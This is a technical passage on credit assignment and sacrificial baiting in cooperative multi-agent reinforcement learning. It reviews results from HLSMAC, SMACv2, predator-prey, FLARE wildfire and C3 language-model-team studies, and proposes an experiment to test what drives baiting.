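The scenarios in *HLSMAC* come closer to testing sacrifice than SMAC's maps do, because their designers built them so that a direct attack usually loses. Each of the twelve scenarios is based on one of the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a collection of Chinese proverbs about cunning in war. The designers trained 21 multi-agent algorithms for 2 million steps with default settings. QMIX won 88% of battles in a scenario where one unit has to take control of the strongest enemy, and 85% in one where fake units frighten the enemy off. It won 1% in a third scenario and none in the other nine.

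Two scenarios resemble the decoy game. In "Lure the Tiger Down the Mountain", eight Marines and two Siege Tanks guard a base and leave only after one of the learners' units has died, which gives the others a chance to attack the base. In "To Catch Something, First Let It Go", 24 Zerglings face six Marines and two Siege Tanks that stay dug in until the tanks have killed at least three Zerglings. None of the 21 algorithms won either scenario.

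Poor credit assignment could explain these failures, but so could the reward. Unlike SMAC's default, it charges the team for half of the damage it takes and 5 points for each death. Three dead Zerglings with 35 hit points each therefore cost

$$3 \times (0.5 \times 35 + 5) = 67.5$$

points before scaling, a third of the 200 points for winning. The default settings could also be at fault, since QMIX went from 0% to 100% on corridor when Hu and colleagues tuned it without changing its mixer.

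A third scenario needs a decoy that doesn't have to die. Two transport aircraft feint at the enemy's main base, the defenders return to protect it, and the Marines attack the second base, which the defenders have left. QPLEX won 86% of these battles, VDN 14%, and QMIX and COMA none. One version of weighted QMIX won 83% and the other 0%, although both use the same kind of mixer for the agents' values. The scores don't correspond to how the methods divide credit.

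A high win rate can mislead too. RIIT won 93% of battles in "Secretly March to Chencang", where Zerglings are supposed to burrow or take a detour to avoid the enemy's advance, but the designers found from replays that its team did not follow this stratagem.

### Baiting with closed eyes

A replay shows what a unit did but not whether it was responding to anything. *SMACv2* tested this on the original SMAC by training policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity number, so the agents could not see allies or enemies. The training algorithm could still use the full state.

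| SMAC maps | Result of the blind policies |
|---|---|
| bane_vs_bane, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, 2s3z | MAPPO did as well blind as with its usual observations |
| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | Much worse than with observations, but still with high win rates |
| 2c_vs_64zg | Blind MAPPO learned nothing, but blind QMIX did well |
| corridor, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m | Neither blind method learned a good policy |

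At least one blind method learned something useful on ten of the fourteen maps. In a second experiment, the designers trained a network to reproduce a trained QMIX team's value from the time step alone. The network's typical error was 5–10% of the average value for most of a battle and peaked at about 15%.

A blind policy could still bait. It can use the identity number to give each unit its own list of moves, and these memorised lists can work repeatedly because SMAC's battles start alike. In the decoy game, an optimal policy needs no input except the identity number. Agent 1 always lures, agent 2 always fights, and the team gets 10.

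This matters most for the LAN teams that baited on 3s5z, where blind policies do as well as sighted ones. On corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, a successful team has to react to what it observes. But the experiment blinded every unit, so it can't show which ones need to see. The five Zealots that fight may depend on their observations while the sixth repeats a fixed run. Hiding only the bait's observations would show whether it needs them.

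Memorising a run still requires credit assignment, because an agent has to learn that a sequence ending in its own death leads to a better return. But memorisation is a reason not to describe the bait's move as a tactical judgement about the enemy.

### Counting behaviour in every run

*Coordination Matters* shows that methods with similar returns, averaged over all runs, can differ widely in how well their agents coordinate. In its main task, agents spread out over a grid to carry out jobs. If several agents choose the same job, the closest one keeps it and the others lose a turn. The researchers compared 276 pairs of methods, with five seeds per method. In 121 pairs, the average returns differed by at most 1%. In 31 of those 121, one method had at least twice as many clashes over jobs as the other, and in 38, one method's agents lost at least twice as many turns as the other's.

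The researchers then retrained three methods with a penalty for each agent that lost a clash and kept everything else the same. Clashes fell by 22.4% for FDQN (a variant of Q-learning), 11.7% for QMIX and 3.8% for independent Q-learning, while the original return changed by less than 0.4% for each. A reward term can therefore change how a team behaves with almost no change in its score. Independent Q-learning still clashed about three times as often as FDQN after the penalty, so reward design didn't explain everything.

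Counts of a behavior also need to be read alongside task performance. In a warehouse task, MAPPO's robots almost never blocked each other's moves, while independent PPO's did so about fourteen times as often. But MAPPO's robots rarely blocked each other because they did little useful work, delivering 0.12 shelves per episode compared with 2.7 for independent PPO's. Counting units that die far from their teammates would be a similarly misleading measure of self-sacrifice, since it would include pointless deaths.

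Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, use a better measure for teams of two, which they call "the pair beats its parts". Let C(1,2) be the rate at which two trained predators catch prey together, and let r stand for a predator that moves at random. The pair's gain from hunting together is

$$\big[C(1,2)-C(r,r)\big]-\big[C(1,r)-C(r,r)\big]-\big[C(r,2)-C(r,r)\big]$$

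This score is the trained pair's gain over two random predators, minus the sum of the gains each trained predator produces with a random partner. The score is zero if the two predators ignore each other.

The same formula applies to payoffs in the decoy game. Two random agents average 6. A lurer with a random partner averages 5, and a fighter with a random partner averages 7. If agent 1 lures and agent 2 fights, the team gets 10, and the gain is 4 − (−1) − 1 = +4. If both fight, the team gets 4, and the gain is −2 − 1 − 1 = −4. The measure distinguishes the sacrifice from the case where both agents choose the action that looks best on its own, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret a video.

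### Two predators, two prey and four learning methods

Atif and colleagues used this measure to test whether learning the value of joint actions helps agents coordinate. Two predators chase two prey on a 5×5 or 8×8 grid with a few obstacles. A predator earns 100 points for a capture and loses 5 per step, and potential-based shaping rewards it for getting closer to the prey. An episode ends after two captures or 200 steps. The researchers tried three speed settings (equal, faster predators, faster prey), each with limited and unlimited stamina, and trained for 200,000 episodes with ten seeds in each main condition.

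All the methods store their values in tables, so a neural network can't be the cause of any difference between them.

| Method | What it learns | Reward | How each agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | The value of its own five actions | Its own | Its own best action |
| Independent Q-learning with team reward | The value of its own five actions | The team's total | Its own best action |
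| Central Q-learning | The value of the team's 25 joint actions | The team's total | The action with the best average over everything the partner could do |
| Central Q-learning with joint execution | The value of the team's 25 joint actions | The team's total | Its part of the best joint action |

The last two differ only in how they use the table, but in the decoy game this changes what the agents do. A perfect table lists 10 for a successful lure. Averaging over the partner's actions gives each agent 7 for Fight and 5 for Lure, so both fight, whereas under joint execution they choose the lure.

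Before computing any coordination measure on the trained agents, Atif and colleagues saved twelve time-stamped predictions and set the rule for judging them. This made it harder to choose a favourable measure afterwards from the seven they used. A difference counted only if it went the same way in at least eight of ten seeds, passed a corrected significance test and reached a minimum size. They report eleven verdicts for the smaller grid: three supported, five refuted, and three partly supported or not supported.

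Every trained team checked beat random teams, but central Q-learning did worse than independent Q-learning for both predators and prey. On the 5×5 grid, 22 of 24 comparisons were significant, and on the 8×8 grid all 24 were. Central predators took up to 18.2 more steps to capture prey, and central prey survived up to 24.4 fewer steps.

Central predators didn't coordinate better either. On the small grid, they caught prey together less often than independent predators in all twelve comparisons. Trained predators of both kinds tended to approach a prey from the same side, and a pair did better together than its members did separately in only two of 24 combinations of method and setting. Both of those combinations used independent predators, and the advantage disappeared when the agents stopped making occasional random moves. On the large grid, no team coordinated.

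Joint execution produced one clear gain, on the 5×5 grid with faster prey and unlimited stamina, where it cut capture time from 40.8 steps to 23.7 (42%) in all ten seeds. These predators outperformed their parts and surrounded the prey from opposite sides more often. On the 8×8 grid, joint execution was 6–15% slower than ordinary central Q-learning in every setting.

The likely reason is that the agents had filled in less of the table on the large grid. On 14–27% of visits to a state on the small grid, the team had never tried the joint action it rated best there. On the large grid, this happened on 80–94% of visits. Every value started at zero and most rewards were negative, so an untried action looked better than most tried ones. Choosing the best-rated joint action therefore often meant trying a new one.

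Because of the same gap in experience, the comparison depended on how the code broke ties between actions. When several actions tie, the usual code for independent Q-learning picks the first one in the list, while the code for central Q-learning picks at random. With these defaults on the 8×8 grid, episodes between two independent teams were shorter than episodes between two central teams in five of six settings. When both methods broke ties at random, central teams had the shorter episodes in five. At equal speed, for example, independent teams' episodes were 5.5 steps shorter with the defaults but 5.6 steps longer with random tie-breaking.

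The first action in the list was a move to the right, so agents with the default rule tended to move in the same direction. This raised a measure of how much one predator's move reveals about the other's, although the predators weren't coordinating.

Atif and colleagues also measured the effects of the team reward and the joint table separately. At equal speed on the small grid, the team reward lengthened episodes by 3.3 steps compared with individual rewards, and the joint table added another 4.3. When they removed the shaping reward at equal speed, the gap between central and independent teams shrank to at most 1.4 steps on both grids. Shaping can therefore cause most of a difference between two learning methods, even when it doesn't change which solutions are best.

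The main limit is that one predator can catch prey alone. Teamwork could speed up the hunt, but the task never required it, so the results were unlikely to reveal whether a method was good at coordination. Atif and colleagues built a version that needs two predators for each capture but did not run it. Predators also don't die in this game, so the results concern coordination and have no direct bearing on sacrifice.

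### Changing only the credit signal

Few experiments hold the reward, exploration and tuning fixed and change only how each agent gets its credit. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) comes close to this, using a simulated forest fire called FLARE. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft try to contain a fire that spreads partly at random. The simulator can save its full state at any moment, including its random number generator, and replay from there with different actions.

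All four versions use MAPPO and train for the same number of steps with eight seeds. The score measures how long each part of the map burned, averaged over 30 new fires, so lower is better.

| What each agent learns from | Burn score |
|---|---|
| The shared team reward | 26.6% |
| A local reward for treating cells on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Credit from a learned critic like COMA's | 27.0% |
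| A difference reward, computed by replaying the step without the agent's suppression | 20.9% |

The difference reward beat the shared and local rewards on all eight seeds. The learned critic also gives each agent individual credit, yet it did no better than the shared reward. This may be partly because four of its eight runs ended with action scores outside a limit in the code, where the policy can no longer change. Without the limit, the learned critic still scored 27.3%, against 26.6% for the shared reward.

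A difference reward can also change the agents' objective, as in the locked-door example. In FLARE, an aircraft can't drop water next to a ground crew, so a crew could raise its own credit by standing in the aircraft's way and treating the fire itself. The lower burn scores suggest that this did little harm, but the gain reflects both better credit assignment and a slightly different objective.

The replay in this experiment covers only one step, so it would not credit a lurer for a reward that arrives later. In the stretched decoy game, the lurer dies at step 3 and the reward arrives at step 40. Replaying step 3 alone gives the same reward whatever the lurer does, so the lurer's difference reward is 0.

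### Checking credit against the simulator

Moghaddasi also used replays to test the learned critics. For one agent at one saved moment, the simulator tried each of its 20 possible actions and played on to the end of the fire, 16 times per action. All 20 actions faced the same random events, which removed much of the noise from the comparison. Four trained critics explained 91–95% of the variation in the team's return, but the credit they gave to single actions was 9 to 16 times too large. At earlier moments, with 64 replays per action to reduce noise, it was 20 to 42 times too large.

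A critic can forecast returns well and still assign credit badly because most of the variation in the return comes from differences between fires. Suppose that returns range over 20 points across fires and that a single action changes the return by 0.01. A critic whose errors average 0.5 forecasts returns very well, but the credit it computes by subtracting one forecast from another is mostly error. In 19 to 47 of the 64 cases checked for each critic, all 20 actions led to exactly the same return in every replay, and the critic still gave some of those actions credit.

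Credits that are all too large by the same factor would do no harm, because PPO rescales them before each update. Whether the critic ranks the actions correctly matters more, but the evidence on this is weaker, because even 256 replays per action left too much noise to establish the true order. There is still a strong hint that the rankings are wrong, since each critic ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, which do very different things. Untrained critics showed the same pattern.

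Credit assignment is easier to check in teams of language models. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that if the agents read only a written record, restoring the record restores the whole situation. Their method, C3, returns to one message, samples several alternatives, lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one, and compares the final rewards. Because it uses final rewards, it would also credit a message that looks bad at first but helps later.

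One test of C3 used a team in which one model writes a plan for a maths problem and another writes the solution. The reference came from continuing each alternative 16 times. C3's ranking of the alternatives, based on four continuations, had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference, compared with 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29, and two to four times as much data did not close the gap.

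In this case, better credit assignment came with better team performance. With the same starting model and the same number of attempts per problem, C3 scored 82.8% on a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives one score to the whole attempt and 69.3% for MAPPO with a learned critic, all averaged over five seeds. C3 also arranges its attempts as branches from a shared beginning, so credit assignment isn't the only difference between the methods.

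Exact replay also has a limit in long chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half and ranked the alternatives with each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 for a team of two and 0.01 for a chain of ten. Noise grew only moderately. The correlation fell mainly because the first message in a long chain made little difference to the result, so there was hardly any true credit to detect.

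*Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, 2023) had earlier measured contributions in more ordinary multi-agent games. The method copies the simulator at every step, replaces one agent's action with doing nothing, and defines that agent's importance as the average drop in the team's reward. In a foraging game and a warehouse game, this measure correlated strongly with the Shapley value and with individual rewards that the agents never saw. It also takes far less computation than the exact Shapley value, which took about two hours per step for a team of 20.

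But like FLARE's difference reward, it only looks one step ahead. On SMAC's MMM2 map, the best known strategy requires some of the Marines to die early. Mahjoub and colleagues found that the agents' scores on this map split into clear groups, and they point out that dead Marines can't contribute to the remaining steps. An agent used as bait would get a low score for the same reason, even if its death decided the battle.

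Neither of the two 2026 studies includes an agent that dies for its team, so no one has yet checked learned credit for a sacrifice in this way.

### A test for baiting

An experiment on baiting could combine these methods by varying how much the reward penalizes losses, whether the training data already contain successful baiting, and which rule assigns the credit. The decoy game shows what to expect from each change.

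One test subtracts c points from the team's reward for each agent that lures, and compares c = 0, 3 and 7. The sacrifice earns 10 − c points, while fighting together earns 4. Luring is therefore the best choice at c = 0 and c = 3, but not at c = 7, where it earns only 3. Agents that still lure at c = 7 are responding to something other than the reward.

**The seeded data.** Fill part of the replay buffer with episodes from a pair that already knows the trick, with agent 1 luring 90% of the time and agent 2 fighting 90% of the time. Let the rest of the episodes come from agents that act at random. If we fit each method's values perfectly to this fixed buffer, the pair chooses the sacrifice once the seeded share passes a threshold:

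| Method | Share of seeded episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | about 31% |
| VDN | about 45% |
| QMIX | about 82% |

Independent learners need the least help. In the seeded episodes, agent 1's lure and agent 2's attack usually occur together. An independent learner credits its lure with all 10 points, while VDN attributes some of them to the partner's attack. QMIX learns the sacrifice only once the reversed roles are rare, because its mixer can't assign high values to both versions of the sacrifice without also overestimating a worse joint action.

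The seeds must include failures. If they contained only successful sacrifices, QMIX's best fit would keep both agents fighting no matter how many we added, because more examples of a payoff of 10 don't correct its estimate for fighting together. In real training, the agents would also add their own episodes to the buffer, so these thresholds indicate the order of the methods but not exact numbers.

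To isolate the effect of the credit rule, an experiment on the corridor map could compare independent Q-learning, VDN, QMIX and LAN with the same network sizes, exploration schedule and tie-breaking rule. Two controls would deliberately disrupt credit assignment. The first would end each unit's data at its death, so that it gets no credit for a later win. The second would feed the agents' values into QMIX's mixer in a random order, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues did on two other maps, so that the mixer can't learn a lasting weight for any unit.

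Six credit rules, three penalty levels for losses (including zero), seeded or unseeded data, and ten random seeds make 360 training runs. Repeating the 120 zero-penalty runs with a second optimiser would show how much the results depend on tuning.

After training, the researchers would count the battles that each team won by baiting. To measure what the bait's run was worth, they would save the moment when the unit leaves its teammates, then replay the battle with the unit leaving and with it staying to fight. StarCraft II makes this hard, but SMAClite runs in Python and researchers can copy its state. (Its Zerglings are worse at surrounding a group, so the two games may reward baiting differently.)

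Such a replay should be less noisy than the ones in FLARE, because it changes a whole plan instead of one step. If leaving raises the chance of winning from 50% to 90%, then 32 replays of each version measure the 40-point difference with a standard error of about 10 points. The same replays would also check a learned critic. In the battles where the unit stays, an accurate critic should give the unit's actions negative credits that add up, on average, to what the team loses because it stayed.

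| Explanation | As the charge for losses rises | When the data include baiting | When the credit rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward design | Baiting becomes rarer under every rule | Little changes | Little changes |
| Exploration | Little changes while baiting still pays | Baiting becomes common under every rule | Differences between rules mostly disappear |
| Tuning | No consistent pattern | Results depend on the optimiser | The order of the rules changes with the optimiser |
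| Credit assignment | Baiting continues under some rules until it stops paying | Some rules keep the tactic and others unlearn it | The broken controls bait less, and the learned credits match the replays |

The results of the two controls could also differ. If teams stop baiting when a unit's data end at its death but continue when QMIX's mixer receives the agents in random order, then baiting depended on passing later reward back to the unit's actions before it died, but didn't require lasting weights for individual units. LAN's claim about credit between agents would then need other support, such as evidence that a baiting unit's learned advantage for running matches the measured effect of its running on the battle.
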